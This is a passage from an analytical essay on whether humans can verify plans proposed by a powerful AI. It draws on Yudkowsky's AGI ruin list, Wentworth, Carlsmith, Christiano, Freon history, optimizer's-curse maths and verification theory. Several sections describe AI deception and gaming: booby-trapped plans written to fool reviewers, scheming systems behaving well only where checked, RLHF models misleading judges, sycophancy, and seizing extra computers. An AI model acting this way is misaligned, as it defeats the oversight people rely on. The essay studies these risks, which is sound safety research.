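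A cruder rule, such as refusing to release large amounts of any gas that never breaks down, might have stopped Freon without any knowledge of ozone chemistry. Reviewers can apply such a rule without tracing a plan's results, so premise 4 is too strong as it stands. But the rule would also have stopped persistent gases that do no harm, and families would have gone on keeping sulfur dioxide refrigerators in their kitchens.

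The Freon case is limited evidence for Yudkowsky's argument. It shows that a design can pass every test and still do global damage, but not how often this happens, since people remember Freon because it went wrong. Freon also came from a human search with no hidden aims, and people found the problem in time to act on it.

### Where is the line?

Yudkowsky applies his conclusion only to pivotal acts, so its scope depends on how much of the useful work people might want from a plan-only system counts as a pivotal act. In the 2021 conversation, Ngo pointed out that AI systems already outperformed people at quite a few tasks without being able to take over the world. He asked what Yudkowsky thought separated those tasks from the ones where people could not make a superhuman system safe. Yudkowsky agreed about existing systems and said the question had no very simple answer. He said part of the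 difference was generality, the ability to learn new fields, as humans learned to fly into space although evolution had never trained them for it.

The point at which a system becomes dangerous may differ from the point at which reviewers lose track of a plan. A chess engine plays moves that no grandmaster could have found and many cannot explain, but those moves have no effects beyond the game. Chemists found Freon within days, and it affected the whole planet. Reviewers' ability to rule out harm seems to depend more on how far a plan's effects reach than on how hard the plan was to produce. If so, review does not stop working at any single level of difficulty, and some plans that were easy to produce are harder to clear than some brilliant ones.

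Yudkowsky concentrates on pivotal acts because he thinks a weak system that does only safe things would leave everybody else free to build a dangerous one. Once one group can build dangerous AI, he expects others to follow within months or a few years, so he thinks the first group must use its system to stop them. His stand-in for an act of the required size is "burn all GPUs", meaning that tiny machines would find and destroy the chips on which AI runs. He calls this a mild overestimate of what is required and does not advocate it.

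Ngo suggested two less dramatic plans. An AI might help countries monitor one another's AI projects well enough for the United States and China to cooperate, or it might produce evidence of the danger convincing enough to make world leaders slow down. Yudkowsky replied that countries do not behave the way the first plan would require, and that if it were feasible, people could start on it without an AI. He thought the second would amount to superhuman manipulation, about the worst field in which to trust an AI.

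The first reply assumes that if people could do something, they would already be doing it, but they may lack staff, money or agreement rather than knowledge. An AI that drafted and translated inspection procedures for every data centre in the world might save officials years of work using only facts they could check. In item 30, Yudkowsky observes that the AI must know at least one thing people did not, namely that this sequence of actions leads to the result they want. That is true, but people may still be able to trace the sequence once they see it. Some answers are hard to find and easy to check, such as the combination of a safe. Premise 3 needs the unknown facts to be about how the world works, as they are for the air conditioner, and not merely about which familiar steps to take.

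Yudkowsky could reply that this kind of paperwork would not stop a determined competitor, and he may be right. But that is a claim about politics and the pace of AI development, and the reasons to doubt it are different from the reasons to doubt a claim about what reviewers can see.

If AI improves gradually, people will have more time with useful systems whose plans they can still follow. Yudkowsky guessed in 2021 that the period of roughly human-level AI would last less than five years. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and one of his best-known critics, has been associated with the more gradual view. In a comment on *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026*, an April 2026 reassessment of the list, a reader reports that Christiano now thinks a slow transition, by his own definition, is only about 40% likely. The same reader considers Christiano's forecasting record slightly better than Yudkowsky's.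 This evidence is second-hand and concerns speed rather than review, but a faster transition would shorten the period on which the more hopeful side relies.

### How DeepMind's alignment team rated the items

In 2022, eight members of the alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, rated how much they agreed with each item on the list. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues published the results as *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, noting that the opinions were their own and not the company's. Items 28 and 36, on the AI's larger range of options and on human weakness, were among those with the most agreement. Item 30, which states the conclusion, was among the most controversial.

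Two people commented on item 30, and both disagreed with it. One wrote that verifying a plan is easier than generating it, which in effect denies premise 3. The other objected to the idea of a pivotal act. One person strongly agreed with item 29, about the opacity of the real world, and thought it especially important where people cannot easily observe consequences or tell what caused them. Another mostly agreed but thought reviewers might be able to evaluate the system's reasoning instead, which depends on how transparent its plans are.

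The team disagreed most with Yudkowsky's framing of what the AI is for. They thought somebody had to end the period of acute risk, but didn't think a small group had to do it with one dramatic act. One respondent thought an understandable strategy on a human timescale would probably be enough. Another suggested using AI to explain the risks, improve regulation or get people to adopt stronger restrictions. They were also divided over whether narrow AI could do enough, and the first crux they listed was how powerful a plan needs to be to save the world.

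These ratings come from eight people at one laboratory, and the survey used a single scale for whether people accepted a statement and how much they thought it added to the risk. People often accepted a statement but disagreed about how much it added to the risk, and their answers tended to fall in the middle. Some respondents also rated one-line summaries instead of the original items. The survey's author later wrote that the ratings probably still held, perhaps with a slight shift towards disagreement, but she had not repeated the survey. She had also become somewhat more optimistic about global cooperation, which is relevant to how drastic an act anyone would need.

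### From unforeseen to catastrophic

Premise 4 alone does not imply disaster. Nearly every invention has had effects that nobody foresaw, and most of those effects were minor, local or even welcome. If reviewers had to trace all of a plan's results before approving it, they could never approve anything, whether it came from an AI or a human engineer.

Yudkowsky writes that he would accept a powerful AGI that carried out a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. By that standard, a committee that could not exclude every harm might still reasonably go ahead if it had grounds to think the worst harms were unlikely. His conclusion therefore has to rest on a claim that catastrophe is likely, and items 28 to 30 contain no such claim. If they are right, they support the claim that reviewers cannot tell harmful plans from harmless ones when the plans are very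 powerful.

Review that cannot tell harmful plans from safe ones leaves the harmful share of approved plans at h, the share among the system's proposals. If h is one in a million, this matters little. If h is one in two, a committee that trusts its own inspection will approve a catastrophic plan about half the time.

Larger plans probably do have a higher h. One leaking refrigerator makes no measurable difference to the ozone layer, and Freon damaged it because people used so much. A plan to change the whole world has to act on a great deal of it, so there are more ways for it to break something important. But h also depends on how the plan was produced. A plan found by an ordinary search over cost and toxicity could look as good to the committee as one proposed by an adviser with aims of its own, and the chance of a disaster could be very different.

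## Where could harm in a plan come from?

A plan can be harmful even if its author meant no harm. The people who ask for it may leave out a requirement. Most of the plans that would meet the request may be harmful, or people may choose among plans in a way that favours those that look better than they are. The system may also have a goal its users do not share and write the plan to achieve it. Any of these would raise h, the harmful share of the system's proposals, but they involve very different assumptions about the system.

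### A requirement that nobody stated

*The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, a 2020 forum post by alignment researcher John Wentworth, gives a simple example. Someone asks GPT-N, a hypothetical future language model, to design a cheap fusion generator that a person could build in a garage. The design works, its owner shares it online, and soon people everywhere have cheap, clean power. The owner never thought to ask whether someone could easily turn the generator into a bomb. GPT-N would have answered yes, but nothing in the request called for that information. Eventually someone discovers how to do it, and then anyone can build a thermonuclear weapon at home.

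In this scenario, GPT-N is skilled, has no hidden aims, does what its user asks and would answer a question about bombs truthfully. The fault is in the request, which left out weapons just as the refrigerant company's specification left out rubber seals. Wentworth concludes that a system is not safe if its safety depends on a person asking the right questions. He compares tool AI to a table saw, which is safe only if its operator uses it safely. That is usually enough for a saw, because everyone can see how it might hurt them, but not for a design whose dangers its users don't know.

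Wentworth would rather have the system's designers deal with the danger, because they need to get it right only once, while every user could forget. If each of 1,000 users had a 99% chance of thinking about bombs, about ten would still not think of them, and one published design is enough to create the danger because nobody can take it back once it is online.

One reader objected that nothing is guaranteed to be safe. Accident rates have probably fallen for centuries as people learned to handle dangerous technology, and the reader thought people could keep learning until AI systems were able to do most of the checking. Another reader saw the scenario as a misuse problem, which would remain even if every AI did exactly what its user wanted, and suggested controlling access to the model. Both points are reasonable, but a committee deciding whether to publish the design would still need to know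 about the bomb.

Yudkowsky had described a more extreme case in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). His "Outcome Pump", an earlier version of the broken time machine in his conversation with Ngo, resets time repeatedly until a specified outcome happens. A man in a wheelchair, whose mother is trapped in a burning building, wants her alive and well, but he sets the pump only to favour futures in which she is far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Each exception he adds removes one bad path and leaves countless others, so Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". In a 2024 note, he stresses that this is a claim about how much information a system's goal would have to contain, not a claim that an AI would be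 unable to learn what people value.

If the Outcome Pump had printed its plan first, the man would have seen the gas main in it and pressed cancel. An unstated requirement is most dangerous to users of a plan-only system when they cannot tell from the plan that it breaks the requirement, as with the bomb.

In the forum discussion *what are the known difficulties with this alignment approach*, one participant points out that someone specifying a fusion reactor might limit radiation but forget about toxic chemicals, waste heat or magnets that disrupt nearby electronics. Another suggests asking for smaller pieces, such as an auxiliary power system built from a given set of parts, and having people check each one. This would help people find a fault in a single piece, but perhaps not a bomb that depends on how the pieces fit together.

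Current language models do fill in many requirements that their users leave out. The computer scientist Stuart Russell once imagined an AI that, when told to cure cancer quickly, gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad gave the same goal to GPT-4o, by then an old model, and it listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours, it refused and gave moral reasons. The list is better evidence than the refusal, because Thorstad's follow-up question named the harm, which the owner of the fusion generator did not think to do.

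### Most of the plans that would work

Wentworth also thinks harm can come from the nature of difficult tasks. In *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, the LessWrong writer Raymond Arnold gives a partly fictionalised account of a conversation with Wentworth, who asks him to imagine every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. Most workable plans involve acquiring resources, because resources help with almost anything. Most ways of acquiring resources conflict with human values, because those values are complicated and few plans happen to respect all of them.

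On this view, an oracle that prints a plan from near the top of the list will probably print a dangerous one, even though it is not an agent and means no harm. The researcher Arnold imagines, who would read the plans and discard the unfriendly ones, might not recognise which plans are unfriendly and might have to read an enormous number before finding a good one. Wentworth thinks people picture asking for 100 plans and finding that half are reasonable.

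Readers of the conversation disagreed about how much this rarity matters. One measured it in bits, each of which halves the number of candidates. Finding a plan that is one in a hundred takes about 7 bits, and finding one in ten billion takes about 33. This reader saw no fundamental obstacle to getting from 7 to 33, since people can double-check plans and combine several sources of information. Another reader imagined 10⁵⁰ bad plans for every good one. Reviewers who wrongly approved only one bad plan in a million would then approve 10⁴⁴ bad plans for each good one.

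Nine independent reviews of that quality would be enough to reverse those odds, as long as the reviewers also approved the good plans. But reviewers' mistakes are rarely independent, as a third reader pointed out. For example, nine chemists reviewing Freon in 1930 would all have missed that it damages the ozone layer.

Ngo replied to Arnold by replacing "cure cancer" with other goals, including beating a grandmaster at chess, proving the Riemann hypothesis (a famous conjecture about prime numbers), founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same form for each goal, yet chess programs beat grandmasters by searching through moves and evaluating the results, without trying to gain power. Ngo was willing to suppose that the argument works for taking over the galaxy, but nothing in it shows whether it also works for curing cancer.

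Several people answered that a chess engine is safe because its programmers limited its options to legal moves. A general system that knew about the outside world might find drugging the grandmaster more reliable than playing well. Ngo agreed that a highly agentic and intelligent system would probably do undesirable things with almost any task. But he was asking about the first system able to do a given task, which he hoped would be much better at science than at taking over the world.

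Another reader suggested that the danger depends on how a system's answer reaches the world. If the answer must be a chemical mixture to inject into a patient, tiny machines that seize power in order to do cancer research would technically count as a cure, but they would need a huge number of coordinated parts, and ordinary drugs are much simpler. If the answer is a program running on a server, it has to gain some influence over people before it can treat anyone, and the step from there to seizing power is much smaller. The refrigerant search is like the drug search because none of its million candidate fluids can raise money or hire staff, whereas a strategy to end a war could include doing both.

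Soares argued that nobody can write out a full plan for a long project in advance. A chess program cannot list all its moves before the game, because they depend on the opponent's. He expected an oracle given a very hard task to find no plan, to run out of time or memory, to propose running another AI that would make decisions as events unfolded, or to ask for constant updates and reply with one baffling step at a time. People would then have to make sure the other AI was safe, or trust the oracle to choose the steps. Soares thought a great deal of fast trial and error might be enough to cure cancer, but he knew of no pivotal act that looked so easy.

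A committee could refuse any plan that includes running another AI. This would rule out some ambitious projects but would barely affect a refrigerant company.

### What counting can show

Wentworth infers what a search will probably find from what most plans are like. Carlsmith discusses a similar inference in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether training might produce AI systems that pretend to share their developers' aims in order to gain power later. One reason for concern is that a very wide range of goals could lead a system to pretend. But Carlsmith warns that strong selection during training could outweigh this. For example, 100 extra training updates could provide 100 bits of selection, cutting the possibilities by a factor of about 10³⁰, if each update at least halved those that remained.

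In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope apply the same reasoning to a case with a known answer, a neural network trained on 992 of the 100 million possible four-digit addition problems. There are astronomically many ways to get those 992 right and nearly all the rest wrong, and very few ways to get all 100 million right. By this reasoning, the network should memorise its examples and fail on new ones, but in fact such networks generalise. Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility an equal chance unless there is a reason to favour some of them.

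That principle gives different answers depending on how someone divides up the possibilities. *counting arguments in ai safety*, a forum post, illustrates this with a puzzle by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand. Suppose a triangle with equal sides has its corners on a circle, and someone draws a random straight line from one point on the circle to another. The puzzle is how likely the line is to be longer than a side of the triangle. The chance is 1/3 if the two endpoints are chosen at random, 1/2 if the line is drawn at right angles to a radius through a random point on it, and 1/4 if the line's midpoint is chosen at random inside the circle. "Random" has no definite meaning until someone says how the choice is made. In the comments, the post's author still accepts that counting arguments provide some evidence.

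In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares such arguments to the creationist argument that a working protein is too unlikely to have arisen by chance. Evolution modified proteins that already worked rather than picking at random from all possible ones. Similarly, AI developers modify systems they already have and train them largely on human data. Gyges extends the criticism to arguments that an outcome must be bad because there are so many ways for things to go wrong.

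These criticisms are mostly about what training produces, but they also weaken Wentworth's argument about plans. A language model learns from human writing, and hardly any human proposal for curing cancer involves overthrowing a government. If the model suggests only a few plans, they will probably resemble plans people have already made. A search that examines a billion plans and keeps the one most likely to work would be less tied to familiar ideas.

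The comparison with neural networks also has limits. Engineers can test an addition network on problems that were not in its training data, and they have spent decades discarding methods that fail such tests. Nobody can run a comparable test on plans whose harm might take forty years to appear.

Even if most good plans involve acquiring resources, it matters how much they acquire. Thorstad distinguishes between power being useful for a goal and an agent seeking so much power that it permanently disempowers humanity. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. Likewise, a plan to acquire resources might be to apply for a research grant.

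Thorstad also criticises a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), which people often cite as mathematical support for instrumental convergence. Roughly, if you take any set of rewards and shuffle them among the situations an agent could reach, at least as many shuffles favour keeping more options open as favour having fewer. An agent that has been shut down has no options left, so most shuffles favour staying on. Thorstad replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of situations in which the agent does harmless things like counting sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most shuffles favour going there. Nobody believes developers could make agents safe by offering them Dreamland, so the number of situations an agent could reach is a poor guide to what it will do.

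Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but thinks the claim may predict little, because people often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. He thinks it predicts more about agents that have a good chance of getting absolute or nearly absolute power. If he is right, the plan-space argument should worry people more when they ask for a pivotal act than when they ask for a refrigerant.

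### Choosing the plan that reviewers like best

Suppose now that most proposals are ordinary and the reviewers are competent. The refrigerant system draws up n plans, the committee gives each one a score, and the company carries out the plan with the highest score. Call a plan's true value v and the committee's error e, so that the score is

s = v + e.

Suppose v and e are independent and normally distributed (following the bell curve), each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An average plan has a value of 0, and a plan with a value of 1 is better than about 84% of plans. The committee is unbiased, since its errors average zero.

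The scores have variance 1 + 1 = 2, so the highest of n scores is on average √2 times the highest of n draws from the standard bell curve. Since value and error vary equally, on average half of any score is value and the other half is error, which gives

expected value of a plan with score s = s/2.

The highest of 100 draws averages about 2.5, so the best-looking of 100 plans appears to be worth about 3.5 but is worth about 1.8.

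| Plans considered | How much the chosen plan seems to be worth | What it is worth | What a perfect committee's choice would be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

With a million plans, the committee overestimates its choice by about 3.4, although its errors over all the plans average zero. This is because a plan is more likely to rank first if the committee has overrated it. *The Optimizer's Curse* (James Smith and Robert Winkler, 2006) describes this effect and recommends adjusting estimates towards the average before relying on them. Here the committee should halve every score. It would still choose the same plan, but it would not approve a plan worth 1.8 believing it was worth 3.5.

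Considering more plans is still worthwhile in this model because the chosen plan keeps getting better. Even with only 100 plans, the chosen plan has about a 1% chance of being worse than the average one. Selection for approval makes the committee overconfident, but it does not lead to disaster.

That changes if the committee sometimes makes very large errors. Suppose one plan in 1,000 has a feature that fools the committee into adding 10 points to its score. A set of 100 plans will usually contain none of these, and the chosen plan is worth about 1.6 on average. A set of 10,000 will contain about ten, and one of them will almost certainly win. The chosen plan is then worth only about 1.1, so the longer search produces a worse plan on average. More generally, errors have "heavy tails" if huge ones are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. If the tails are heavy enough, the winner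 of a very long search is almost always the plan with the largest error, and on average it is hardly better than a plan picked at random.

Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso proved a related result about training in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). If the errors in a system's reward have heavy tails, the system can get arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than before training, even if training penalises it for straying from its original behaviour. If the errors have light tails and are independent of true value, training does make the system more useful. They also tested some existing reward models, which predict which answers people will prefer, and found errors consistent with light tails.

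Some experiments have nevertheless found that too much optimisation makes results worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. They trained smaller models to imitate its judgements and then optimised a language model's answers for the smaller models' approval. The large model's score for the answers rose at first and then fell, even as the smaller models' scores kept rising. When they optimised by generating many answers and keeping the best-looking one, the large model's score followed the formula

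R = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the optimisation has moved the answers away from the language model's usual ones, and α and β are constants. The score is highest at d = α/2β, and beyond d = α/β the answers are worse than with no optimisation at all. Larger imitations delayed the decline.

Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found a similar problem with human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. The judges had three to ten minutes to assess each answer. Training did not make the model better at reading comprehension or programming, but it made people more likely to accept wrong answers, by 24 percentage points for reading and 18 for programming. Nobody had asked the model to mislead anyone. For plan-only systems, this would raise *a*, the share of harmful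 plans that reviewers approve.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The update had done well in tests and in trials with users, although some expert testers thought it felt slightly off.

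Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Participants in their experiments rated flattering answers higher in quality. The study concerned personal advice, and a review committee that measures physical properties, such as boiling points, should be harder to flatter.

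Searching too hard for approval may also produce useless plans rather than dangerous ones. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital system that generates many plans for operations, estimates how likely each one is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit and picks the one with the lowest estimate. They expect a longer search to find plans that confuse the estimator, such as cleaning the operating room constantly and never operating, rather than plans to blackmail the hospital's managers. Surgeons would notice that at once, but the refrigerant company might miss a dangerous fluid, since a search for fluids that pass a 90-day toxicity test could favour one that takes ten years to hurt anyone.

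In *Quantilizers* (2016), Jessica Taylor suggested one way to limit the damage. Instead of taking the best-looking plan, the system picks at random from, say, the top 1% of the plans that an ordinary source, such as a group of human chemists, would produce. No type of disaster can be more than 100 times as common among the chosen plans as among the ordinary ones. If one ordinary plan in a billion is catastrophic, at most one in ten million of the chosen plans will be. The company gives up the exceptional plans that only a longer search would find, and the guarantee is weak if the ordinary source often produces dangerous plans.

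### A plan written to deceive

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, imagines people asking an AI for a plan to build nanomachines and getting a booby trap that looks like the right plan. To rule this out, Byrnes says, they would need to be confident that the system was trying to do what they had asked, which would require solving the whole problem of AI alignment. He also does not see how they could understand the finished plan well enough to be sure it was not a trap.

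Byrnes also worries about what the system might do before anyone has a plan to review. He thinks a plan requiring new insights could only come from something like an agent, which chooses papers to reread and sets itself side tasks, such as learning more about boron chemistry. This is harmless if the system only reads and thinks. But it could also seize extra computers to learn more chemistry, and the committee's vote would then come too late to prevent it. Byrnes knows of no way to make sure that a powerful system never tries this. Tallinn raised a similar worry with Karnofsky in 2011.

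The booby trap requires much more of the system than Wentworth's generator does. The system must have an aim of its own that the plan would serve, and it must be able to predict what its reviewers are likely to miss. The calculation with independent errors then no longer applies, because it assumes that plans with harms the committee overlooks come up by chance and that the search favours them. A deceptive planner would put the harm where the committee was least likely to look.

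How likely such a planner is depends partly on whether scientific skill brings other skills with it. In their 2021 conversation, Ngo told Yudkowsky that evolution had hardly optimised human brains for science, so it should be much easier to build an AI that matched Einstein at science than one equally good at taking over the world. Yudkowsky agreed up to a point, but thought Ngo underestimated how much the two abilities have in common. He compared it to training a system to drive red cars, which would also teach it to drive blue ones.

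But the ability to write a booby trap does not give a system a reason to write one. Thorstad (2026) reviews cases in which AI systems learned the wrong goal, such as an agent that was supposed to open chests with keys but learned to prioritize collecting the keys. He thinks that none of these mistakes comes close to the scale that arguments for catastrophe require, and that many of them involve very simple systems. He acknowledges that a system with hostile aims would have a reason to hide them, which makes it hard to know how reassuring the lack of examples is.

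Wentworth considers unasked questions the more central danger, while Byrnes leans towards thinking hidden aims are at least as central. The difference matters when a committee questions the system about its plan. GPT-N would have told the generator's owner about the bomb if he had asked, but a system that had deliberately designed the generator to be a bomb would have assured him that it was safe.

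## Is checking a plan easier than making one?

A committee that cannot trust the system's answers has to judge the plan for itself. That helps only if judging a plan takes less skill than designing one. If assessing the fluid took as much skill in chemistry as designing it, the refrigerant committee either could not do it or would hardly need the system. Yudkowsky and his more hopeful critics disagree about how often people can check work they could not have done.

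Christiano thinks checking a plan is nearly always easier than making one. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), his reply to Yudkowsky's list, he called the claim that people could not verify an AI's pivotal proposals probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He wrote that it does not match experience in research and development, where verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He gave no further argument, and had warned that he stated most of his disagreements without one. He also had outputs other than pivotal proposals in mind. He expected AI systems to suggest ideas, find problems in them and propose repairs well before the systems became catastrophically dangerous, and he thought this work could reduce the danger without any single pivotal act.

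Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI at the time, listed the idea that checking work is easier than producing it as one of five reasons for hope in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He called it "a very general principle that holds across many domains", including alignment research. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he used computer code as an example. People are bad at finding every bug in a large program, but if a second AI model points to a possible bug, they can much more easily tell whether it is one.

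Leike admitted exceptions to the principle that checking is easier than making. Encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption, and signing your name is easier than telling whether a scribble is your signature. Someone in the audience pointed out that digital signatures work the other way, because only the holder of a secret key can make one but anyone can verify it. Leike thought the question was whether the principle fails for tasks people care about. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he claimed only that it holds for many such tasks.

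### Answers that come with a certificate

Computer scientists have an exact version of the idea. A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a short certificate, meaning a piece of evidence that lets a program confirm the answer quickly. More precisely, there must be a checking program V such that, for every input x,

the answer for x is yes if and only if V accepts (x, c) for some certificate c.

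The length of the certificate c and the running time of the verifier V must both stay below some polynomial in the length of the input x, such as its square or cube. This rules out checks whose running time doubles with every extra digit of x.

Checking an answer can take much less work than finding one. To find a divisor of 8,051 between 2 and 100, someone could try the prime numbers in order and would succeed on the twenty-third, 83. Anyone given 83 can confirm it with one division, since 83 × 97 = 8,051. The gap widens as the numbers grow. In *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, Cook (2024) describes multiplying two 1,000-digit primes and asking someone to recover them from the product, which is practically impossible, though checking an answer takes a split second. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei gives the example of Sudoku, where solvers try many candidates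 but can see at once whether a finished grid is right.

Anyone can check a proposed factorization by multiplying the factors, whoever supplied them. Even a hostile superintelligence could not make 83 × 96 equal 8,051. A committee that received only outputs it could check this way would be able to use a system it did not trust at all.

Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are harder to solve than to check, though nobody has proved it. But NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it cannot show how common easy checking is. Wentworth makes this point in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) and applies it to buying a refrigerator. He cannot write a program that accepts a refrigerator only if it is the best one by his long-term values. If an AI gave him a mathematical proof that a certain model was best, he could not tell whether the proof's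 assumptions described his values correctly.

One reader objected that choosing a refrigerator is not a hard problem in the technical sense, because nobody has stated it as a formal problem. That is right, but it means that NP is a poor guide to most plans, whichever side cites it. The theory applies only after someone has written a verifier, a procedure for checking proposed solutions, and nobody knows how to write one for a plan to end a war.

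NP is also asymmetric, since it guarantees a certificate for "yes" answers but not for "no" answers. The same asymmetry applies to side effects. One rotted seal is enough to show that a refrigerant does damage, but there is usually no equally short way to show that it does none.

### When making is easier than checking

Wentworth has also given an example in which checking is harder than making. It is easy to write a program that finishes, but Turing proved that no method can determine, for every program, whether it will finish.

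A reader replied that customers can reject work that is hard to check, and gave the example of a pile of sand that must be more than 6 inches tall. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take very precise instruments, but the customer can ask for a taller one. Similarly, a customer who wants a program that finishes can send back any program that does not obviously do so, and a refrigerant committee could refuse every design it found hard to judge.

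This remedy fails if a plan looks obviously fine but isn't. Wentworth thinks checking a plan tends to be harder than making one when there is an adversary, even an implicit one, because the checker has to be right about every plan anyone might submit. He added that reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every mistake, and that almost nobody would think themselves competent to review if missing one meant a death sentence. The reader answered that nobody would be competent to write papers either.

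Both remarks are fair, and together they show that "easier" is the wrong standard for safety. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors with a tenth of the author's effort has the easier job, but would be a poor safeguard if one missed error could kill millions. Wentworth complains that his chair, keyboard and other household goods have flaws he didn't notice when he bought them, such as a desk arrangement that gives him a sore neck. But as one reader replied, testing a chair for comfort is still much easier than building a better one.

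Even if checking a plan is easier than making one, reviewers may not keep up when there are many plans. If a committee can check in a day a fluid that would take it three months to invent, checking is roughly 90 times quicker. But if a system proposes 500 fluids a week, hundreds will go unchecked each week. In his newsletter, Jack Clark reports on an economics paper that predicts human verification will become the general limit on growth, because the cost of automating work is falling exponentially and people's capacity to verify that work is not keeping pace.

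The reader who proposed the pile of sand had a stronger argument that flaws are easier to recognise once someone else points them out. An expert may need weeks to find a security hole, but can then prove it exists by breaking into the system. The reader had also looked at some entries to the Underhanded C Contest, in which people write innocent-looking programs that secretly misbehave, and thought lay people could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once somebody showed them. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice flaws that remain hard to see after an explanation, so a lack of recorded examples proves little. He pointed to jury trials, where lawyers explain the holes in each other's cases and juries still often reach the wrong verdict.

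Code is an unusually favourable example because someone can run it, whereas a jury cannot replay a murder. A helpful critic therefore adds more when reviewers can test what the critic says.

### Judging the output and judging where it came from

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith distinguishes two ways of evaluating work. Output-focused evaluation examines the work itself, and process-focused evaluation examines whatever produced it. To judge whether a string theory textbook is accurate, a reader can study its arguments, or look into its authors' reputations and how their peers reviewed it. People usually do some of both. A detective may believe a suspect's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because the suspect seems unable to invent anything so detailed. The same alibi would be much weaker evidence if the suspect were a superintelligence.

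Carlsmith observes that even ordinary laboratory tests may depend on trust in the maker. A buyer testing whether a solar cell works may be unable to rule out that an extremely capable adversary could make a cell that passes every test and still doesn't work. If so, the tests are convincing partly because an ordinary company made the cell. Checking a factorization by multiplying the factors doesn't require trusting whoever found them.

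For the refrigerant committee, judging the process helps to estimate h, the share of proposals that are harmful, while judging the output determines how much less often reviewers approve harmful plans than harmless ones. Suppose a company will accept one harmful plan among every 10,000 it approves. If 1% of proposals are harmful, its reviewers must approve harmful plans only about a hundredth as often as harmless ones. If they approve harmful plans a ninth as often, the company needs a system that proposes fewer than about one harmful plan in 1,100. So a committee could make up for weak checking with good evidence that the system rarely proposes harmful plans.

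To get such evidence, Carlsmith suggests studying how a system behaves where people can still check it. They might train it on easy physics problems, test whether it stays reliable on harder ones, and use the result to predict its behaviour on problems too hard for them to check. This would not work if the system were scheming (hiding its own aims), like the deceptive planner Byrnes feared, because it could behave well on every problem it expected people to check.

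Carlsmith also sorts research by the evidence people have for judging it. In "number-go-up" work, a measurement is enough to judge the result. In "normal science", people can run experiments or check mathematics, but they also need judgement to interpret the results. In "conceptual research", they can only think and argue. Einstein's relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it counts as normal science here because physicists could test its predictions and follow its mathematics. Carlsmith thinks people have judged normal science well but have a poor record in philosophy, futurism and some political debates, where disagreements tend to last.

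He hopes to automate experimental alignment research first, then use it to improve methods for judging conceptual alignment research. He is less confident this would work if the AI researchers are scheming. Scientists have a good record of catching one another's errors, but they have rarely faced colleagues intent on sabotage. He asks whether a team of biologists somewhat better than any alive today could falsely convince the whole field that they had cured cancer. He does not claim to know, but he thinks experiments would constrain them more than argument alone would.

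### Five outputs, from a proof to an alignment method

An AI system might propose an assay or an alignment method, and people would check each differently. An assay is a laboratory test that measures one property, such as how tightly a protein sticks to a virus. An alignment method is a way of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend.

| Output | What reviewers can check | What they may miss | Is it easier to check than to make? |
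|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-readable proof | Every step, with a program | Whether the theorem states what they meant | Yes, whoever wrote it |
| Protein for a given use | Its performance in an assay | Effects the assay does not measure | Yes, for the measured property |
| Bridge design | Its strength under listed loads | A load nobody listed | Usually, if the design is a familiar type |
| Economic policy | Some parts, through trials | Slow effects, and what would have happened anyway | Not reliably |
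| Alignment method | Behaviour in tests on existing systems | Behaviour of a more capable system with more to gain | Only in part |

Yudkowsky accepts that proofs are easier to check than to make. In a 2021 conversation, Ngo asked him whether an AI could make dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky said that if people could save the world with an AI that only proved theorems, and did not have to explain them to anybody, that would immediately become the obvious line of research. He added that he would not know how to build such an AI safely.

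He then imagined aliens who would hand over a safe superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a claim about whole numbers whose proof mathematicians dispute. He thought people could plausibly survive in that case. They might build a fairly shallow system that learned a great many patterns of proof by practising against itself and searched very deeply, without understanding mathematics as people do. He was not sure this would work, but nothing in his view of intelligence ruled it out.

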